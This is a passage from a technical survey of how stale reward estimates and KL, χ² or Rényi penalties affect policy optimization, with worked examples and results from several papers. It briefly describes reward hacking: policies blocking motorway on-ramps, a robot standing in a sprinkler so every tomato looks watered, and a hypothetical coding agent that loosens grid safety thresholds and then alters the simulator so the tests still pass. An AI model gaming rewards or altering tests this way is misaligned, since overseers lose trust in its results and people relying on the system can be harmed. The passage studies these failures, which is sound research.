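At $\lambda=3.4$ in the collapse, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement of 0.080, while this one guarantees 0.099, which equals the actual improvement. The match is exact because, with only three answers, the remainder is determined up to its sign. In this bound, the penalty's weight relative to the predicted improvement is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}/\rho$. With the same monthly decay, this weight is 0.33 after one month, 0.92 after six and 1.56 after a year.

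To use either objective, developers need an estimate of $\rho$. Liu and colleagues suggest getting true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, computing the correlation, and using the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 new human scores gave a correlation of 0.735, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.63 to 0.81, and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ could be from 0.58 to 0.78.

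### Similar actions can lead to different places

The χ² argument also holds for problems with many steps if the divergence compares occupancy measures and values are averages per step. The usual penalty, however, compares action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties are identical for single answers, but the penalties can differ greatly when actions affect later states.

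They construct an example with four states, two of which serve only to keep the rewards positively correlated. In the third state, the agent can stay or leave for the fourth, from which it never returns. The current reward is $+1$ in the third state and $-1$ in the fourth, and the stale reward reverses these signs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reference policy that leaves with probability 1 percent at each step splits its discounted time about evenly between these two states. A policy that leaves with probability 2 percent spends only about a third of that time in the state where the current reward is $+1$. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the third state is just 0.004.

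From this example, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very general class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee improvement. They fix the penalty first and then choose a horizon long enough that it fails. If the developer knows the horizon and the drift has a limited range, a sufficiently heavy penalty on actions can give a guarantee, because the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence between action probabilities. The weight needed grows with the horizon.

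Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward is short commutes. The unpenalized policy blocked motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster.
- In pandemic control, the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy counts the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health.
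- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered.
- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for people.

Occupancy measures are hard to compute, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and estimated the divergence from its outputs. The table gives median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty weight for each method:

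| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
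| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Without a penalty, the policy performed worse than the reference policy in every environment. The penalties differed most in glucose monitoring, where penalizing divergence in actions gave no improvement, while penalizing divergence in occupancy gave most of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can differ very little from the reference policy in each action, yet let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, the advantage of χ² over KL was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

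The proxies in these environments were wrong from the start and did not become outdated, so the experiments test the algebra but provide no evidence about how real preferences change. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer with only an outdated estimate does not have.

Liu and colleagues compared their robust method with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the same environments. They standardized the rewards and measured worst-case return over all rewards with an assumed correlation. In traffic, the worst-case return was about −19,600 with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and −268 with the robust method. In the pandemic, it was −5.3 million and −63. The figures are so extreme because the worst-case reward can be enormously negative in states that the reference policy almost never visits. Few real changes of mind would change the reward in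 this way.

On the actual true reward, the results were mixed:

| Environment | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | The same, discriminator trained longer | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
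| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | not run | 16.32 |

The robust method scored lower in three environments and higher in two, where longer training of the discriminator accounts for nearly all of the gain.

Increasing the penalty as a reward estimate ages protects a policy only if training actually keeps the policy near the reference. Liu and colleagues trained policies for assumed correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in four environments, all except RLHF. A correlation of 0.1 implies a very heavy penalty, which should keep the policy close to the reference. But in all four environments, the policy trained for that correlation had a true return well below the reference policy's, for example −18.5 in the pandemic environment and 0.13 in the tomato environment. The theory doesn't predict this, so the likely causes are errors in the estimated occupancy or unstable training.

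### Mixing, sampling from the top and stopping early

A penalty is one way to be conservative. A cruder way is to choose a policy at random at the start of each episode, following the greedy policy with probability $\alpha$ and the reference policy otherwise. The performance-difference lemma still applies, because *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) proves it for new policies whose behaviour changes over time.

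The occupancy measure of the mixture is the weighted average of the two occupancy measures, and value is linear in occupancy, so

$$V(\pi_\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,V(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\alpha\,V(\hat\pi).$$

The mixture's value is linear in $\alpha$, so under any given reward it never exceeds that of the better of the two policies being mixed. In the collapse, the mixture's value falls steadily from 0.37 to 0.10 as $\alpha$ rises, while the KL-regularized policy's value reaches 0.47 along the way. This is because the KL-regularized policy first moves probability from A to B, while the mixture only adds probability to C.

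A mixture does not improve the guarantee either, because both the promised gain and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ are proportional to $\alpha$. If the greedy policy has no guaranteed improvement, neither does any mixture. Mixing can still reduce worst-case regret by hedging between different possible changes, as it did for two tied answers. The argument about the guarantee assumes the agent tosses the coin only once. An agent that tosses it again at every step can reach states that neither policy would reach alone, and its value need not be linear in $\alpha$.

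Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions. If the fraction is measured by reference probability, no answer becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so the average loss from fallen rewards is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's loss. In the collapse, a quantilizer with $q=0.4$ gives B with probability 0.875 and C with probability 0.125, for a current value of 0.625. At $q=0.05$, however, it gives only C and is as bad as the greedy policy.

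Stopping optimization early can also give a better result than either not optimizing or optimizing fully. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) treats each reward as a direction in the space of occupancy measures, which is a solid with flat faces. The angle between two rewards measures how differently they rank policies. Steepest ascent moves in the direction of the stale reward until it reaches a face, then continues along the face, where the stale reward rises more slowly per unit of distance.

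Suppose the current reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the stale one. A step is certain to raise current value only if its direction is within $90^\circ-\theta$ of the stale reward, which means the stale reward must rise at more than $\sin\theta$ times its fastest possible rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping as soon as the rate drops below this threshold gives the best worst-case value along the path.

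In the running example, steepest ascent moves in a straight line until A has probability zero, leaving B with 0.44 and C with 0.56. From there it can only exchange B for C, and its rate of ascent drops to 0.37 of the maximum, so the rule stops there if $\theta$ is above 21.8°. When only C's reward falls, this is also the angle at which C stops being better than B. If C's current reward were 0.6, $\theta$ would be 32.7°, and stopping would give a current value of 0.64, compared with 0.395 for the reference policy and 0.6 for the greedy one.

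In the full collapse, the angle is just over 90° and the rule does not allow even the first step, although the correlation under the reference policy is 0.71. The angle weights all answers equally, while the correlation weights them by how often the reference policy gives them. For a language model, the angle would give equal weight to every possible string of text, and most of those strings are gibberish. The correlation is therefore more useful, and it can be estimated by sampling.

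Karwowski and colleagues tested their rule in gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones, with random true rewards and proxies at various angles from them. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If the assumed limit on the angle is too low, the rule can stop too late, and in the worst case it protects no better than optimizing without it.

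## Which changes a KL penalty protects against

A KL penalty protects against some changes much better than others, even though it contains no information about which answers people have changed their minds about. We can identify the changes it protects against by treating it as a defense against an adversary. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that maximizing a penalized reward has the same value as a game in which an adversary alters the reward and is penalized for each alteration. Brekelmans and colleagues converted the adversary's penalty into a limit on its alterations, which gives an explicit set of changes that a policy can withstand.

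### The adversary's budget

For one prompt, let $\Delta(a)=\hat r(a)-r(a)$ be the fall in an answer's reward. This is the drift with its sign reversed, so a rise counts as a negative fall. The adversary may choose any falls that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda\Delta}\big]\le 1.$$

To see how much damage this allows, define $q(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(a)}$. The budget means that $q$ sums to at most one. A policy $\pi$ then loses

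$$\mathbb E_\pi[\Delta]=\frac1\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}=\frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\Big].$$

The last sum is never negative, because $q$ sums to at most one, and it is zero only when $q=\pi$. So the adversary can take away at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda$, which is exactly the penalty, and does so with the falls

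$$\Delta(a)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The penalized objective $\hat V(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})/\lambda$ is therefore the policy's lowest value under any change within the budget. The worst change lowers the reward of each answer that training made more common and raises the reward of each answer that training made rarer. For the running example at $\lambda=3.4$, it looks like this:

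| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Trained probability | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Stale reward | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Worst change in reward | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Reward after the change | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

All three answers end up with the same reward, which Brekelmans and colleagues call the indifference condition. Husain and colleagues prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward, but every policy is optimal when all answers have the same reward. The regularized policy differs from the others because the adversary can't push its expected reward below 0.549. The same budget would bring the reference policy down to 0.415 and the greedy policy to about 0.12. The greedy policy does so badly because it always answers C, so the adversary can offset a large cut to C's reward by raising the rewards for A and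 B, which the policy never collects.

### Changes inside and outside the budget

If one answer's reward falls even slightly and no other reward rises, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ exceeds one and the change is over budget. Strictly speaking, the guarantee therefore excludes the simplest kind of preference change, in which people come to like one answer less and feel the same about the rest. Because the exponential is convex, the budget also implies that $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta]\le0$, so under every change it allows, the reference policy is at least as good as the stale reward indicated.

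A change is in the protected set only if the reward of each answer with reference probability $p$ falls by no more than $\log(1/p)/\lambda$, however much the other answers' rewards rise. At $\lambda=3.4$, that limit is 0.15 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.88 for C. The set also shrinks as optimization gets stronger. Near $\lambda=0$, it includes any change that doesn't lower the reference policy's average reward, but in the greedy limit it includes only changes in which no reward falls.

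A small adjustment extends the guarantee to changes that are over budget. Let

$$c=\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda\Delta}\big].$$

If we subtract $c$ from every fall, the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ becomes exactly one and the change fits the budget. Adding the constant back lowers every policy's value by $c$, so

$$V(\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi)-\frac1\lambda\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-c.$$

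We can think of $c$ as the cost of covering the change. Husain and colleagues' price, which they derive for a uniform reference, becomes $(\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\lambda\Delta}]-1)/\lambda$ for a general one. That is never less than $c$, so the budget gives the better guarantee. In the collapse, where C falls by 0.9, the price at $\lambda=3.4$ is 0.30 and $c$ is 0.206:

| Optimization strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 10 | greedy |
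|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized objective | 0.415 | 0.473 | 0.549 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| Cost of cover, $c$ | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.206 | 0.601 | 0.900 |
| Guaranteed value | 0.370 | 0.384 | 0.343 | 0.130 | 0.100 |
| Actual current value | 0.370 | 0.435 | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.100 |

The guarantee is exact at both ends and loose in between. At $\lambda=3.4$, where the policy's value is near its maximum, the guaranteed value of 0.343 is below the reference policy's value. The largest improvement it guarantees is about 0.014, even though we calculated $c$ from the exact drift. The χ² bound guaranteed an improvement of up to 0.057 while needing only the standard deviation of the drift. It guarantees more because it uses the policy's actual movement, whereas $c$ is the same for every policy.

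### Why rare answers are cheap to cover

For a single answer with reference probability $p$ whose reward falls by $\delta$, the cost of cover is

$$c=\frac1\lambda\log\big(1+p\,(e^{\lambda\delta}-1)\big).$$

At $\lambda=3.4$, a fall of 0.9 costs 0.21 to cover if it affects C, 0.62 if it affects B and 0.76 if it affects A. With weak optimization the cost is close to $p\delta$, the reference policy's own loss. With strong optimization it is close to $\delta-\log(1/p)/\lambda$, which approaches the whole fall. The change from one to the other happens around the point where $p\,e^{\lambda\delta}=1$, or

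$$\lambda=\frac{\log(1/p)}{\delta}.$$

This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that protection sacrifices fairly little value while $\lambda$ is below that ratio. For the collapse, the ratio is $3.0/0.9\approx3.3$, very close to the strength at which current value peaks.

The agreement is partly luck, because the rule does not account for the other answers. If B's reward had been 0.95 instead of 0.7, the rule would still give 3.3, but current value would peak near $\lambda=6.3$. Favoring B over A would add more value, and C's probability would grow more slowly relative to B's. In the mild fall, the rule gives a limit of 15, although C is still the best answer and current value keeps rising beyond that limit. The rule can therefore show when protection from a KL penalty starts to require a large sacrifice, but not whether that protection is needed.

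It does help explain why KL penalties are useful in practice. Lambert describes over-optimized language models as producing nonsensical text. The reference policy rarely produces such text, so a weak penalty is enough to protect against a reward model that overrates it. If the reference produces a type of gibberish one time in a million and the reward model overrates it by a full point, the limit on $\lambda$ is about 14. Changes in people's preferences can just as easily affect fluent answers that the reference gives often, and protecting against those errors takes a stronger penalty.

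### Real changes and the adversary's choice

The adversary picks the changes that do the most harm to this particular policy. People change their minds for other reasons, so their changes may look quite different. In a small grid example from Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst change lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. People who no longer valued the pill would have no obvious reason to start valuing the water.

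When the reward of the old default A falls by 0.2, the real change is even opposite in direction to the adversary's, which raises A's reward. Protecting against this fall means giving up 0.135 at $\lambda=3.4$, but the trained policy gives A so rarely that it loses only 0.037 from the fall.

One common pattern of change, regression to the mean, resembles the adversary's. In the Gaussian model, if stale and current rewards have the same mean and variance and a correlation $\rho$ below one, high-scoring answers fall on average and low-scoring answers rise. With $\rho=0.6$, an answer one point above the average loses 0.4 points on average, and an answer one point below gains 0.4. The adversary removes the differences between answers completely, but regression only shrinks them, so stronger optimization still raises current value. A change that resembles the adversary's therefore doesn't necessarily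 justify a penalty.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related objection to using worst cases in general. It argues that the worst possible value is a poor benchmark for misalignment because it describes a capable agent that deliberately does the opposite of what people want. The usual worry is about an agent that pursues something else and does harm as a by-product. The paper proposes measuring harm on a scale between two other values: the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The argument is about agents, but a similar point applies to rewards, since people don't change their minds in order to lower a policy's score.

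### A reference that people no longer accept

Every change within the adversary's budget leaves the reference policy at least as good as before. For other changes, $c$ is at least as large as the reference policy's own loss, $\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta]$. The guarantee therefore gets worse whenever people turn against the reference policy's usual behaviour. This could well happen, since developers often train the reference model on examples about as old as the comparisons.

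The penalty also preserves faults that don't lower the stale reward. If people used to like two answers equally and now object to one of them, the stale reward still scores them equally, so they keep the same proportions as in the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied a similar situation with a small model that answers 64 multiplication problems. Their automatic checker accepts the correct answer to each problem and also one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, that share is the same at every penalty strength, so the penalty neither causes nor corrects the fault.

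Ordinary training doesn't reach that optimum exactly, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. When every problem had its own, the wrong share fell to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems shared one, it averaged 16 percent over ten runs, with a median of 11 percent and one run at 56. At three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose in all ten runs with a shared wrong answer, by an average of 60 percentage points. The checker's mistakes were present from the start rather than caused by a change of mind, but the stale reward would miss a change of mind in the same way. The experiment also shows that theorems about $\pi_\lambda$ can poorly predict what training produces.

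### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee also requires the average of $e^{\lambda\Delta}$ to be finite. If very large falls are too common among the reference policy's answers, this average is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, and the guarantee gives no finite bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined this case for reward models in general. They write the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error, which here is $\Delta$, since $\hat r=r+\Delta$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kt}$ with $k>0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

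The proof works by moving a tiny amount of probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the chance that the reference policy's answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy gives answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its average score is about 15 higher, but its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same shift would raise the average by 10 and produce a KL divergence of about 10.

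These policies are useless, though not necessarily harmful. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average, so the policy performs about as well as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because the estimated reward can rise without limit while the true reward does not improve. They note that training may not find such policies and that a bounded reward rules them out.

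They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. When the exponential averages are finite, the reason is that the weight $e^{\lambda\hat r}$ is the product $e^{\lambda r}e^{\lambda\Delta}$, and under independence the second factor cancels out of the average of $r$. The policy's current value is then what training on the current reward would have given at the same $\lambda$. Drift that is independent of the stale reward is also harmless. The policy selects answers by stale reward alone, so their average drift is the same as the reference policy's, and the average current reward rises by as much as the average stale reward.

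Independence is a strong assumption, and an error that merely averages to zero is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error is zero except for answers with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The highest estimated rewards then belong almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors. Selecting ever higher scores pushes the average true reward towards 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre answers, selection still favours the better ones.)

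To see which case applies in practice, they measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores looked roughly Gaussian on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores also looked roughly Gaussian on 30,000 strings of random tokens, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that string 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

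Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which would not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality. Their measurements come from models at a single date, so they don't capture how much people's views of different answers change over time. Those changes could have heavier tails than the scores.

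Later work has looked for penalties that still hold when tails are heavy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big].$$

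$D_\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ falls to 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$. For the policy that gives million-point answers once in 100,000 attempts, KL is 0.0003 but $D_2$ is about 18. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting $D_\alpha$ limits the rise in average reward if the chance that the reward exceeds $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, though the $1/t^3$ tail in the example does not. The inequality holds for any quantity that meets the condition, so it also limits the loss from drift.

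Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model for training and a stronger one as the judge. The training scores were roughly light-tailed, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of the answers. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties with $\alpha$ from 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because they gave every penalty the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as $\alpha$ grows.

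Tails can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail separately for each prompt and uses it to decide how cautiously to choose among sampled answers. The paper's rewards are bounded, so a heavy tail there means that many answers score close to the maximum. The method chooses more cautiously in that case and more greedily when high scores are rare. It did better than one fixed rule for every prompt on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests.

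### Too little information for strong optimization

Strong optimization can also cause harm without an adversary or extreme errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the harm arises because the estimated reward contains too little information about what people want. According to the paper, a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of people's preferences is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over and stays there. A highly capable agent that maximizes a random reward function is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want.

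An agent whose reward is partly right falls between these extremes. For example, a coding agent might run an electricity grid's software and be rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the values that these two kinds of ignorance produce. They prove that an agent which fully optimizes $\hat r$ can stay above the threshold only if

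$$I(r;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac1{p_{\text{att}}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(v)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the information that the estimate contains about the true reward. The term $p_{\text{att}}$ on the right is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number $v$ is the average value from optimizing a reward unrelated to people's preferences, plus half the standard deviation of the result. $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. If $V^\dagger=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the estimate must contain about 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

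That figure depends on the strong assumption that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Real reward models work because they generalize across outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous if any one group is as hard to reach as a single outcome.

The theorem assumes that the true reward never changes, but it has a consequence for old estimates. If preferences change for reasons unrelated to the estimate, the estimate can't become more informative about current preferences and will usually become less so. An estimate that was just informative enough for full optimization when developers fitted it may not be informative enough a year later.

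Weak optimization needs much less information. Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks' law" uses the same KL-regularized form, with $\lambda$ as the optimization pressure and the best uninformed policies as the reference. They prove that, however small the allowed amount of information, some estimate combined with some positive $\lambda$ beats the reference, as long as the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for every estimate, but the covariance test from earlier shows whether a little optimization helps for a given one. The theorem also doesn't give a safe upper limit for $\lambda$.

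Limiting optimization also limits how much good the agent can do, so Marklund and colleagues call for research into the alternative of updating the reward estimate while the agent is in use. People could correct the agent as they see what it does, and the agent could ask them about outcomes it is unsure of.

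## When the penalty only holds back a better policy

Limiting optimization costs value whenever the stale reward still puts the right answer first. Two versions of the running example are of this kind: the mild fall, in which C is still the best answer, and the fall of the old default, A. At $\lambda=3.4$, the strength at which current value peaks in the collapse, the penalty is expensive in both:

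| Current value | Collapse | Mild fall | Old default falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.295 |
| Stale reward, $\lambda=3.4$ | 0.469 | 0.632 | 0.641 |
| Current reward, $\lambda=3.4$ | 0.574 | 0.610 | 0.705 |
| Stale reward, greedy | 0.100 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

In the mild fall, the regularized policy gets 0.63 and the greedy policy gets 0.80. Of that 0.17 difference, 0.11 comes from still giving A 18 percent of the time, and 0.06 from giving B, which is only slightly worse than C, 59 percent of the time. When the old default falls, the difference is larger, 0.64 against 1.00. New comparisons would not help much there, because a policy trained on the current reward at the same strength gets 0.705. The penalty therefore accounts for 0.295 of the regret and the age of the estimate for 0.064.

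That loss comes largely from the reference policy. It gives A 60 percent of the time, although even the old labellers ranked A last, so it reflects preferences or habits older than the comparisons. A developer who adds a penalty because the reward estimate is a year old may be pulling the policy toward those older preferences or habits. If the reference policy gave all three answers equally often, the same $\lambda$ and stale reward would produce a current value of 0.88.

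### The case for optimizing the expected reward

Developers don't know in advance which of these cases they are in. A Bayesian would treat the current reward as uncertain, average over its possible values, weighted by their probability given the data, and optimize that average without any penalty.

It assumes that the developer cares only about expected value under current preferences, so a policy that is sure to get 0.7 is as good as one that gets 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability.

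It also uses the fact that value is linear in reward, so averaging over the uncertainty affects only the rewards themselves:

$$\mathbb E[V(\pi)\mid\text{data}]=\frac1{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,m(s,a),\qquad m(s,a)=\mathbb E[r(s,a)\mid\text{data}].$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ under the reward $m$, so the best policy is the greedy policy for $m$. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this step in a proof about learning rewards from demonstrations. Once we know the mean, the size and shape of the uncertainty don't matter. A KL penalty can then only reduce expected value, or leave it unchanged if the reference policy already gives only top-scoring answers.

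The step requires that the policy doesn't influence preferences, that uncertainty about the environment is unrelated to uncertainty about rewards, and that the policy won't learn anything more after training. It also requires rewards to be on a common scale across hypotheses about people's preferences. If rewards under one hypothesis are in units a hundred times smaller than under another, that hypothesis will dominate the average only because its numbers are larger.

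*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports Choi and Kim's objection to using the mean at all. The mean includes many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly, so the best policy for it may contradict what the demonstrator did. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reproduce an expert's behaviour, but it doesn't affect the linearity argument, because the policy with the highest expected value need not be the best policy under any single hypothesis.

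The remaining task is to find $m$. Developers have $\hat r$, but whether it ranks answers in the same order as $m$ depends on how preferences drift.

### What the drift process implies

Suppose each answer's reward follows a random walk, changing each month by a random amount that averages zero. The best forecast of a random walk is its last known value. So if the estimate was exact when developers fitted it, then $m=\hat r$ however old the estimate is, and the greedy policy for the stale reward is the best choice.

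The estimate's age still makes that choice less certain. If the monthly steps for B and C are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, then after a year the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.245, and B has an 11 percent chance of having overtaken C, which started 0.3 ahead. But the expected loss from choosing C over B is only about 0.013, because when B is ahead, it is usually only slightly ahead. The regularized policy at $\lambda=3.4$ has an expected value of 0.678, 0.322 below the greedy policy's.

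Rewards might instead regress to a mean, as in the Gaussian example from the previous section. If every answer reverts to one common mean $c$ at the same rate, then

$$m(a)=c+w\,(\hat r(a)-c),$$

where the weight $w$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the estimate ages. Differences between answers shrink, but the greedy policy stays the same.

Under a KL penalty, though, shrinkage changes the policy. Training on $m$ at strength $\lambda$ gives the same result as training on $\hat r$ at strength $w\lambda$. With a monthly factor of 0.95, $w$ is 0.54 after a year, so $\lambda=10$ on the shrunken reward corresponds to $\lambda=5.4$ on the stale one. A developer who keeps a penalty for another reason, such as distribution mismatch, therefore has reason to optimize an old estimate less strongly, but concern about change alone does not justify having the penalty.

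The ranking can flip if each answer reverts to its own long-run mean. Suppose two answers have stale rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 and long-run means of 0.3 and 0.6, because people's high opinion of the first was mostly temporary. If the stale reward and the long-run mean get equal weight, the expected current rewards are 0.55 and 0.65, and the greedy policy for the stale reward picks the wrong answer. The order changes once $w$ drops below 0.75, which takes between five and six months at the rate above.

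Here, correcting the estimate and then optimizing it gives an expected value of 0.65. With a KL penalty toward an even reference policy, the expected value is lower. It is 0.60 at $\lambda=0$, where the rewards don't affect the policy, and falls toward 0.55 as $\lambda$ grows.

A penalty can imitate the correction if the reference policy has the right form. Write $\bar r(a)$ for an answer's long-run mean. With equal weights, optimizing the corrected reward at strength $2\lambda$ from an even reference gives probabilities proportional to

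$$e^{2\lambda m(a)}=e^{\lambda\bar r(a)}\,e^{\lambda\hat r(a)}.$$

This is the KL-regularized policy for the stale reward if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda\bar r(a)}$. At $\lambda=10$, the reference policy would have to prefer the lasting favourite by about 20 to 1, and the trained policy would then give it 88 percent of the time.

In the running example, the reference policy gives A twelve times as often as C. The penalty at $\lambda=3.4$ is therefore the right correction only if the developer believes that people's long-run opinion of A is higher than their opinion of C by $\log 12/3.4\approx0.73$. A language model's probabilities seem unlikely to contain such information. They depend heavily on how common a phrasing is in the training data, and a good answer with a hundred possible wordings gets only a small probability for each.

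Even a developer who held that belief should not use the penalty. Combining those long-run means with the stale rewards gives B the highest expected reward, so the best policy would always give B. That policy has a current value of 0.7 in all three versions of the example, more than the regularized policy gets in any of them. This result is partly luck, because B's reward never changes in the example, but mixing in answers with a lower expected reward never raises expected value.

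### The optimizer's curse

Estimation noise also separates the expected reward from the estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Let $i$ be the chosen option and $j$ the one that is truly best. The choice means $\hat r(i)\ge\hat r(j)$, and $r(i)\le r(j)$ by definition, so

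$$\hat r(i)-r(i)\;\ge\;\hat r(j)-r(j).$$

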